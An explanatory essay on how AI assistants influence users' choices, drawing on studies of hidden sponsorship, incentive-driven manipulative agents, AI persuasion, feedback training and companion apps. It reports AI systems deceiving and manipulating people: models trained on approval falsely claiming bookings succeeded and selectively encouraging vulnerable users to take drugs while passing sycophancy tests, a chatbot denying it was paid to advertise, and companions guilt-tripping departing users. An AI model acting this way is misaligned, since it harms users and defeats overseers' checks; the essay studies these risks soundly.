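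Maria's assistant could influence her in the same way through the number of doctor's visits it assumes. It can then show her the yearly costs and leave the choice to her. She may check the addition and find it correct.

This happens more easily when an agent does the work. A human adviser who recommends a method usually leaves the client to apply it, and the client may then notice how much depends on it. Claude Code applies the method itself, so a suggestion the analyst accepts soon becomes the basis for the next step. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on decisions its author barely considered. A reviewer who checks only for errors will also miss these decisions, because they aren't errors.

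### Giving the agent's reasons as one's own

When the participants explained their choices after the task, 77% gave at least one answer that repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent. In a survey at the end, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of them suspected that somebody had assigned the agent its position. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

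Obozrevatel adds that the agent influenced people who considered the recommendation their own about as much as those who credited the agent with the leading role. If that is right, participants could not reliably tell whether they had decided for themselves.

People can be wrong about the causes of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of the shoppers, and the pair on the far left by only 12%. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choice, so they infer a plausible reason, which may or may not be the real one.

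An agent supplies plausible reasons along with its recommendation, which makes it easy for people to mistake those reasons for the full explanation of their choice. Suppose an analyst follows an agent's recommendation to measure yield per unit of cost, and later has to say why. She remembers a good argument for it and concludes that this argument decided the matter. But if the agent had happened to recommend yield per hectare, she would probably have had a good argument for that and remembered it instead. Her argument is a real reason for her choice, but it doesn't explain why she chose this measure rather than the other.

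The figures of 77% and 15% do not prove that the participants were unaware of the agent's influence. An analyst asked why she chose a measure will naturally talk about the measure, not about where she first heard the argument. Few analysts would credit a textbook or a colleague either. Some participants may have known where their reasons came from and preferred not to say so. According to TecnoAndroid, too, it is unclear whether they knowingly presented the agent's explanations as their own.

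The figures show that a reader of these explanations could not have told how much the agent contributed. But organisations treat a signature under a recommendation as evidence that a qualified person has judged the matter independently. According to Cornelißen, the researchers think this evidence is becoming less reliable. They suggest that teams settle which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them.

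### Persuaded, or just going along?

The trial can't distinguish participants whom the agent persuaded from those who merely went along with it. A persuaded analyst now believes that yield per unit of cost is the better measure and would use it next month without the agent, while one who went along thinks either measure would do and sees no point in arguing. Both give the cooperative the same report. Researchers could tell them apart by giving participants a similar task without an agent some weeks later and seeing which measure they choose.

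Going along with the agent may have been sensible, because both options were defensible, the participants knew little about farming, and the agent seemed useful. Mediafax reports that the agent's users finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for eleven other analysts who had chosen to work without an agent. Three of the 50 users made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the eleven. These differences don't prove that the agent helped, because the analysts who worked without it had less experience on average. But a participant who found the agent fast and competent had little reason to contest every suggestion.

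The agent did not obviously manipulate anyone either. It gave honest arguments, and participants could ask for the other side. TecnoAndroid points out that people do not necessarily give up their intellectual autonomy when they follow convincing and methodologically sound reasoning. This is a fair defence of any single decision, and it would be odd to demand that people reject good arguments because a machine produced them.

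However, the participants did not know that a coin flip had decided which side the agent would take, or that it would argue for that side unless the data clearly contradicted it. Most of them would have wanted to know this. People listen differently to a lawyer than to a judge, even if the lawyer says nothing false, because they know that the lawyer has a side. The participants had no reason to treat the agent as a lawyer. Its interest was hidden from them, although nobody stood to profit from it. The agent's effect was also hidden from those who wrongly believed that they had reached the conclusion by themselves.

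### From one recommendation to a million

The trial makes it possible to estimate how much of an agent's lean ends up in people's choices. Suppose that plans B and C would be equally popular if nobody gave any advice. The assistant recommends B to 60% of users and C to 40%, and 86% of users follow whichever recommendation they get. The share of users who choose B is then

`0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.516 + 0.056 = 0.572`

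The first product is the share of users who hear "B" and follow the advice, and the second is the share who hear "C" and choose B anyway. So about 57% choose plan B. Among a million users, that is 72,000 more than if the assistant had recommended the two plans equally often.

The 86% may well be too high for Maria's case. It comes from agents whose leans had been strengthened and from decisions that cost the participants nothing, whereas Maria will pay for her insurance every month. If only 60% of users followed the advice, 52% would choose plan B, and the insurer would still gain 20,000 customers per million users.

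An even-handed assistant would also change many individual choices. Some people who would have chosen C on their own would take B on its advice, and about as many would switch from B to C, so the totals would stay the same. If the assistant leans towards B and 86% of users follow its advice, 572,000 people choose B, and about one in eight of them would have chosen C if the assistant had been even-handed. None of the 572,000 can tell whether they are in that eighth, and all of them may have good reasons for their choice.

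The same applies to experts who work separately but use the same model. A hundred analysts who consult it may all get the same opinion, whereas they would hear a range of opinions from different colleagues. In a passage quoted by The Insider, Anthropic's researchers warn that AI systems could influence policy decisions and the direction of research through preferences that nobody chose.

### Do experience and warnings help?

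In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) argues that recognising a bad suggestion from an AI system and noticing that it has shifted your whole view of a problem take different skills. Many professionals expect to notice if AI is influencing them. Requarth describes a neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried, because she keeps her mind active and doesn't feel bound by the comments. He accepts that she can recognise a bad suggestion, but she could reject every change the system proposes and still spend the afternoon on a weakness she would otherwise have thought unimportant.

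He supports this with an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price influenced their valuations just as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Their experience gave them more plausible explanations for their valuations, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted.

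Knowing about AI may not help much either. In another study that Requarth describes, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

In an experiment published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, participants wrote essays on contentious issues such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms while an AI system suggested text that favoured one side. According to Requarth, the participants' attitudes moved towards that side. Most did not notice, and most described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced". Their attitudes shifted even when the researchers had warned them beforehand, and stayed shifted when the researchers told them about the bias afterwards.

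The Anthropic trial leaves open whether an analyst who adopts a measure also believes in it. This result helps answer that question because the researchers examined what people thought about the issue, and participants did more than go along. The system suggested the next few words of an essay that they regarded as their own, without arguing with them. Perhaps they found the resulting text convincing partly because they had written it.

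It is not surprising that a general warning failed, because someone who learns that a system may be biased still has to work out which of her thoughts it prompted and how far to correct them. Telling her afterwards may also fail, because by then she may have arguments that seem good to her, and learning where they came from doesn't refute them.

The questions in both of these experiments had no single right answer, so people could follow the system without making a mistake. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro studied what happens when the system is wrong. In July 2026 they released five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The AI's suggestions were deliberately false. TecnoAndroid reports that far fewer people said "I don't know" when they saw a suggestion. Accuracy fell to about a third of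 its level without AI, while people's confidence in their answers almost doubled.

The researchers also paid participants for correct answers and penalised them for wrong ones, which reduced the effect only slightly. People who were going along merely to save effort should have become more careful once mistakes cost them money, so a lack of effort is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Accuracy may have dropped without anyone giving up an answer they knew. Suppose that 100 people face a hard question without AI. Sixty say that they don't know, 20 answer correctly and 20 answer wrongly, so half of the answers given are right. If 50 of the 60 now adopt the false suggestion, only 20 of the 90 answers are right. Accuracy among the answers given has fallen from 50% to 22%, although nobody who knew the answer has changed it. The 50 people no longer realise that they don't know. The researchers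 use the term "Epistemia" for this condition, in which people accept a plausible answer that they would otherwise have checked.

It may help to form an opinion before asking. Boudreaux tells RAND that he sets out his own ideas first because he worries he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him. Cornelißen gives similar advice and also recommends asking the agent for the best argument against its own suggestion. Anthropic's trial offers some support for forming an opinion first. Participants who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case kept it 94% of the time when the agent agreed and 40% when it disagreed. This gap of 54 percentage points was smaller than the 72-point gap among all participants. But people who stated a preference first may have held firmer views, and even most of them gave way when the agent disagreed.

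## Agents that serve an aim the user cannot see

In Anthropic's trial, a coin flip determined which side the agent took, and nobody made money from the outcome. A business can assign its agent a side by the same means and profit whenever a user goes along with the agent.

This is often harmless. The assistant on an insurer's own website recommends that insurer's plans, as customers expect. But Maria thinks her assistant is an independent adviser. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* gives a simple example of the conflict of interest that can arise, in which a sponsored product costs more than an otherwise equal one. An assistant that served only the user would have no reason to recommend the sponsored one.

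### How the aim gets in

The easiest place to put such an aim is the system prompt. The operator adds an instruction to favour plan B, and the model processes this instruction before anything Maria writes. When a new sponsor pays, the operator changes the instruction.

For *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that automates this. If someone asks for a nine-day itinerary in Seoul, the program classes the request as travel and picks a product for that topic, such as Expedia. A model also profiles the user from the chat so far, for example as a man in his mid-thirties who is interested in travel. The program then passes the product and the profile to the language model, with instructions to answer the question and subtly work the product in where it is relevant. When the researchers tried the program on 1,000 real ChatGPT requests, the product appeared in 433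 of the answers. Some placements were very discreet, such as one on Tang's slides in which a user wants help with a personal website and the chatbot's code contains a placeholder link to LinkedIn.

A developer can also build the preference into the model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on chosen examples. Tang and colleagues also did this, with an open model they call Phi-4-Ads. An inspector who read the system prompt of a fine-tuned model might find nothing wrong, because the preference is stored in the numbers that training adjusted.

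The third route is the material an agent retrieves. An insurer might pay a comparison site to list plan B first, and Maria's assistant might then favour plan B because it read about it first, even though the assistant's operator had no part in the arrangement. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures one version of this route, in which the tool servers that agents connect to for outside data also serve them advertisements.

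Placement can promote a product without any promotional wording. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment with a real catalogue of e-books. The researchers secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". In one version, the chatbot listed the sponsored books first in its recommendations but kept their original descriptions.

### Why it looks like ordinary advice

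An advertisement on a search page usually has its own space, so a reader can skip it. A chatbot's answer can mix sponsored content with everything else in the same text and style. Well-known brands also appear in unsponsored answers because they are common in the training text. Some of Tang's participants assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular.

Rereading the answer wouldn't reveal the instruction to Maria, because an instruction can change how often a sentence appears without changing its wording. If plans B and C have equal scores and an instruction raises B's by 1, B's share of recommendations at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 73%. Maria also couldn't distinguish this from a bias that nobody chose.

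### A chatbot that slipped in advertisements

Tang and colleagues told their 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each participant did three set tasks, such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter, then chose a task of their own and chatted freely for a few minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. The first had no ads. The second blended personalised ads into its answers without disclosing them. The third also blended in ads, but showed a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained one. About half the participants in each group used GPT-4o, and the rest used the older GPT-3.5.

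Participants in the two groups with ads saw about eight product placements per conversation on average. Depending on the group and model, 67% to 88% of these participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One thought the chatbot was "just giving suggestions". Across all three groups, only 35% of participants felt able to tell when a chatbot was advertising to them.

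Tang and colleagues report that 51.7% of the study's third group noticed the "Sponsored" label. According to the preprint of *Ads that Talk Back*, 29 people in that group did not notice it, and no more than four clicked on it. The second group's ads had no label, so the figure does not measure how many people overlooked undisclosed ads.

The evidence that the ads changed people's choices is weaker than the evidence about whether people noticed them. In an article republished by Inside Retail, Tang and his co-author Kang Shin write that the embedded ads "influenced people's choices about products", but the researchers did not observe any purchases. They asked people what they thought of the products and whether the chatbot had influenced them. Users of GPT-4o with undisclosed ads viewed the products about 19% more positively than any other group, and their comments more often described some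 influence. Twenty-one people said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life, but this count includes people whose chatbot had no ads. The study had about thirty people for each combination of chatbot and model, and it is better evidence of a shift in attitudes than of a change in behaviour.

The chatbot also performed slightly worse when it carried ads. Tang and Shin put the loss at 3 to 4% on many tasks, while Tang's slides give 2 to 3%. In the preprint's detailed results for the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, the score fell from 30.8% to 28.2% on coding problems and from 64.6% to 62.2% on general knowledge, but rose slightly on a reading test and a science test. An AI judge also marked the version with ads lower in every category of a test of open-ended conversation.

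Unlike the judge, participants who used GPT-4o rated it as more helpful and credible with undisclosed ads than without any, partly because some mistook the advertising links for references. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has no hidden sponsor. They also rated GPT-4o lower across the questionnaire when its ads were labelled than when they weren't. A company that discloses its ads may lose users' trust, which gives less scrupulous competitors a reason not to disclose theirs.

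About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop, instead of clicking on the label. GPT-4o usually complied, but GPT-3.5 struggled to. One participant asked whether someone was paying the chatbot to advertise, and it said no. Another found that the chatbot had praised the design platform Canva in the middle of a cover letter. If the participant had sent the letter, the employer would have read the ad as the applicant's own words.

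Users may be able to counter hidden sponsorship by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding about thirty tokens to the user's question removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested. The exception was harmful sponsored products, a problem that user education would not solve. The remedy takes little effort, but it helps only users who already suspect a sponsor or routinely ask for a comparison.

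### When the hidden aim harms the user

A calorie-tracking app does little harm to someone who wanted a diet plan anyway. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents whose aim directly opposed the user's interests.

Each of the 233 participants worked through either three financial situations or three emotional ones. The financial tasks were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. In the emotional tasks, participants decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, or one with a low price and a costly subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting without reflection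 and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, discussed them with an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had some information about the participant's personality from a questionnaire. The neutral agent's instructions were to help without bias. The second agent's instructions gave it a hidden incentive. It would earn 100 points if the user chose one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. The third agent had the same incentive and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

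| Task | Agent | Shifted to a harmful option | Shifted to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Hidden incentive | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Hidden incentive and strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden incentive | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden incentive and strategies | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden incentive. The incentive raised harmful shifts by 27 or 33 percentage points in the financial tasks, depending on which figures are right, and by about 30 points in the emotional tasks.

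Giving the agent the list of strategies did not change how often people shifted to a harmful option. In the financial tasks, the list seemed to strengthen the change in how people rated the options, but in the emotional tasks the agent without the list had the larger effect. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough for an agent to manipulate people, so doing this takes no expertise.

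That conclusion is right about the operator, who needs to write only a few lines. Tactics may still matter, because the instructions for the agent without the list also told it to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply. The experiment therefore compares an agent that had to find its own tactics with one that received a list, and the first did just as well.

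Participants also suspected the agent without the list less often. In the financial tasks, 13% of those who used it mentioned ulterior motives, compared with 29% of those whose agent had the list and none of those who used the neutral agent. Suspicion was rarer in the emotional tasks, at 8% and 10% respectively. These percentages are minimums, because the researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives and more participants may have had doubts than mentioned them. Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful, including 87% of those who discussed purchases with the agent without the list.

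The harm was hypothetical because participants gave their preferences on behalf of an invented user with an invented budget, and the products had no names or brands. People spending their own money might check, for example, whether a fitness tracker exists. Users of the neutral agent also often moved to a harmful option, so the important result is the difference between the agents, which is large for a single conversation.

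### How persuasive a directed agent can be

Sabour's agents ran on a model from 2024. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled people and found that the models are strong persuaders when instructed to persuade. Their four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than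 the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two studies was higher than the AI average.

The AI likely persuaded people more than human debaters did because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI only tied with debaters the researchers had coached. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

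Claude Opus 4.6 also persuaded people to give more money than human canvassers did. After talking to one or the other, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, though the humans' effect had disappeared by then.

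Persuasion can be strong without being hidden. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people's views changed, and a person's view can change a lot because of reasons she has followed and accepted. Participants had just rated a proposal when their partner began arguing for it, so they could see which position the arguments supported. Hidden influence can also be weak. Putting plan B at the top of a list may persuade hardly anyone, but nothing prompts Maria to object to it.

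However, an operator can combine the two. The operator of Maria's assistant could tell it to argue for plan B with as many facts as possible and not to mention the commission. None of these experiments tested the combination directly, but each half works separately and needs only a written instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls a model can decide which positions it will argue for, which gives its supplier leverage even if every user has equal access.

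### Advertising in the major assistants

As of late 2026, ChatGPT, the largest AI assistant, carries ads that its owner, OpenAI, says are separate from its answers. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported on 21 October that the expansion brought the total to 89 countries, and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since US tests began earlier in the year. Users on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see the ads, but those on the Plus, Pro and Enterprise plans do not. OpenAI is also adding pictorial ads beside generated images. It says these will be clearly labelled, kept separate from the images and have no influence on ChatGPT's answers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026).

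Other companies set different limits on advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared their official pages in May. Google states that ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, within its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Microsoft describes ads in Copilot's search and answers. Meta offers a shopping mode in Meta AI, and Tang and Shin note that it also uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic promises that Claude will remain free of ads, that advertisers will not influence its answers, and that those answers will not include product placements the user hasn't asked for. University of Colorado Boulder's *Prompt response* (2026) describes an advertising campaign that Anthropic based on this promise.

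The companies have a reasonable case for showing ads, since running these models is expensive and few people pay. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites an estimate from early 2025 that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid. OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free and low-cost access, as it long has for newspapers and search engines. When it announced the tests in January, it said that users would be able to see why they were getting an ad and dismiss it, that advertisers would not get their conversations, and that it would keep ads away from health, politics and users under 18. If a labelled box under an answer recommends plan B, Maria knows that someone has paid for the recommendation and can ignore it like any other advertisement.

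Tang's experiment is not strong evidence against this arrangement. There, the ad was written into the answer's sentences and the "Sponsored" link sat below the answer. OpenAI puts the whole ad in a separate box outside the answer, which people may find easier to notice.

But a label on the box gives Maria no information about the answer above it. She relies on the company's promise that advertisers don't influence the answer, which she can't check from her own conversation. An outside tester could check it by comparing thousands of recommendations from before and after an insurer starts to advertise. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* found no publicly documented system that openly auctions places inside the generated text. This is some evidence that companies keep that promise, although a private arrangement would not show up in public documents.

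The separation may also become harder to maintain as the formats change. The Decoder recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy. In September the company began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers. Its October announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026), refers to finding "more native" ways for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. If an insurer's agent is clearly labelled, Maria will know that it represents the insurer. But a label does not reduce the number of claims the agent can make in 15 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

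## How training and feedback can produce influence nobody intended

An assistant can learn to steer people even when its developer only wants satisfied users. If training rewards the assistant for user satisfaction, it can score well by giving better answers or by changing what satisfies users. By contrast, an insurer that wants an agent to favour plan B has to write an instruction or pay for a placement.

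### When approval is the score

Developers who train a chatbot on people's ratings usually train a second program, the preference model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot's language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

An answer can get the same high rating because it was good or because the user has become easier to please. *REALab* (2020) described this problem early. Once an assistant has influenced a user, she may approve of actions she would have rejected at the start.

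Suppose Maria's assistant has ten-turn conversations, and users rate each answer out of 10. They rate every honest answer 7. They also rate the first flattering answer 7, but then they come to expect agreement and rate each later flattering answer 9.

`Honest: 10 × 7 = 70`

`Flattering: 7 + 9 × 9 = 88`

An assistant can learn to flatter without being told to. Because its wording is partly random, some conversations contain more flattery than others. Those conversations get higher ratings, so training makes their wording more likely, and the next batch contains even more flattery. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, even though the developers asked only for higher ratings.

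Flattery can earn a higher total score even if users dislike it at first. If they gave the first flattering answer only 3, flattery's total would be behind after two turns (12 to 14), level after three (21 each) and ahead from the fourth. A developer might therefore decide to count only the next turn or two. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is not a reliable remedy. A recommendation system that counts only the next click is rewarded for showing clickbait, even though users later lose trust and click less. Counting more steps would take the lost clicks into account, but it would also reward slower ways of changing people.

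### Whose preferences count?

The flattered users gave higher ratings, so one could argue that the assistant gave them what they wanted. Whether this is right depends on which wishes count, the ones they had before the flattery or after it.

Standard training maximises a total reward, `Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})`, where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the AI system's action, s_{t+1} is the next situation, and R is the value a person puts on that step. The formula assumes that the person's standards never change. Carroll and colleagues instead write R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system can influence θ, so somebody has to decide which θ to use when adding up the rewards.

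In one example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He initially values this content at −100, but a single exposure converts him, and he values it at +100 from then on. The total value over ten steps depends on whether it is calculated using Bob's preferences from before or after his conversion.

| Whose judgement counts | Total for ten steps of conspiracy content |
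|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 |

Most people would trust the earlier Bob. But the same numbers could describe a pupil who hates her first piano lessons and is later glad that her teacher persisted, and in her case the later judgement seems better. We therefore can't use the mathematics to choose between the earlier and later judgements. Any choice depends on a non-neutral view about which changes are good for people.

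Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules and found problems with all of them. If the initial preferences count, a system that meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist will act to keep him one, even if he starts to have doubts. If the final preferences count, the system has the most freedom to manipulate, because the person judges its influence after being changed by it. Ordinary training on human feedback resembles this rule, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. A much more cautious rule allows influence only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case would prevent the system from acting at all.

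The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. Many cases of flattery are also easier than Bob's. If the assistant agrees with Maria's wrong estimate of her yearly costs, she would probably object both before and after the conversation, provided someone told her about the mistake. Cases are hard when a person knows how she has changed and still approves.

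### Training on simulated users

The ten-turn example is only arithmetic, and real training might never produce the flattering strategy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train models directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies were becoming interested in this feedback because it is free and they have a commercial interest in satisfying users.

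The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which approved or disapproved of its answers. The researchers retrained it on this feedback, collected new conversations with the retrained version and repeated the cycle.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage users from travelling with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and approved if it supported them, so the model learned to encourage them.

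Not all real users of a therapy chatbot would respond like this, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from character traits in the background information it received. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This model did not differ from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers tried two remedies, which worked only partly. They mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

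These experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but they do not show how often this happens in commercial products. The users were simulated, and the researchers describe the feedback in one setting as unrealistic. Most relevant to the ten-turn example, the researchers trained on conversations of only one or two turns. When they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models did not become significantly more harmful.

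*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later reported a milder result for a preference model like those that companies use. The study used 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to confirm a dubious belief or make a personal decision for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each prompt, and a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness selected among them. The selected answers took over the user's judgement about as often as randomly chosen ones would have. On these artificial prompts, the preference model neither pushed the chatbot towards such answers nor corrected the tendency.

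### Adapting within one conversation

Training changes a model gradually, using feedback from many people. Unlike a television advertisement, an agent can also adapt to one person during a conversation, without further training, because the model computes each new token from the conversation so far. If Maria hesitates when the assistant mentions plan B's low premium but asks a question when it mentions hospital cover, its next message can be about hospital cover.

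The technologist Louis Rosenberg has warned about this kind of adaptation. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes it as a four-step loop in which the system tries to influence the user, detects her reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats the process until it gets closer to its objective.

A good tutor uses the same loop to find out which explanation a pupil understands, so the danger depends on the objective. The danger is clearest when somebody has set the objective, such as making a sale. But a model rewarded for approval during training may adapt towards approval even when nobody has set an objective for the conversation. If Maria sounds annoyed when the model corrects her, it may make its next correction gentler, and after a few more turns it may stop correcting her.

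Nobody knows how much this loop adds to an agent's influence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) compares chatbots with social media feeds, which also respond to what people do. A feed mainly chooses among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new argument to suit the user's last reply. The paper hypothesises that this makes the loop tighter, but does not claim to have measured it. Human persuaders adapt to reactions too, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, when the AI had to write at human length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters. This gives little reason to think AI systems are better than people at adapting.

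### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The best evidence from everyday use comes from the main part of the paper by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read and classified the conversations. In a check, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

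The researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact | 0.048% |
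| Value judgement | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements as a matter of routine | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many personal decisions and actions | 0.018% |

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe categories, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate and severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for around 40% of use.

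Reality distortion most often came from the assistant agreeing with users, and it rarely invented things outright. When some users suspected that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, the assistant replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". The users then built on each confirmation, so most of these conversations escalated. This resembles the four-step loop, except that the user set the direction and the assistant followed. In cases of action distortion, the assistant often wrote the full text of romantic or family messages. Some users sent them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

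The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to mention it. The figures for potential distortion do not show that harm occurred, and the models that classified the conversations sometimes made mistakes. The results come from one company's chatbot and may differ elsewhere.

To study changes over time, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over this period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started to leave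 ratings. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain all of the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of distortion. When there were signs of actual distortion, users who had acted against their own values, or accepted a judgement that wasn't really theirs, gave fewer positive ratings than average, and many expressed regret. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave more positive ratings than average. Presumably they didn't know the belief was false, so a developer can't detect the problem from their ratings.

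These ratings do not prove that users preferred the distortion itself, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But a developer who trained a model directly on these ratings would risk rewarding the conversations that most need correcting.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companies can also judge a chatbot by how long people use it. Companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when users stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when someone tries to leave.

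In three sets of chats that researchers checked, about 11% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say it. The researchers also audited six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The companions replied to 37% of the 1,200 farewells with emotional manipulation. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie.

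In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally do little in a chat after saying goodbye, so even this increase may amount to a few extra messages. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the increase. Participants also found the replies manipulative and became more inclined to stop using the app.

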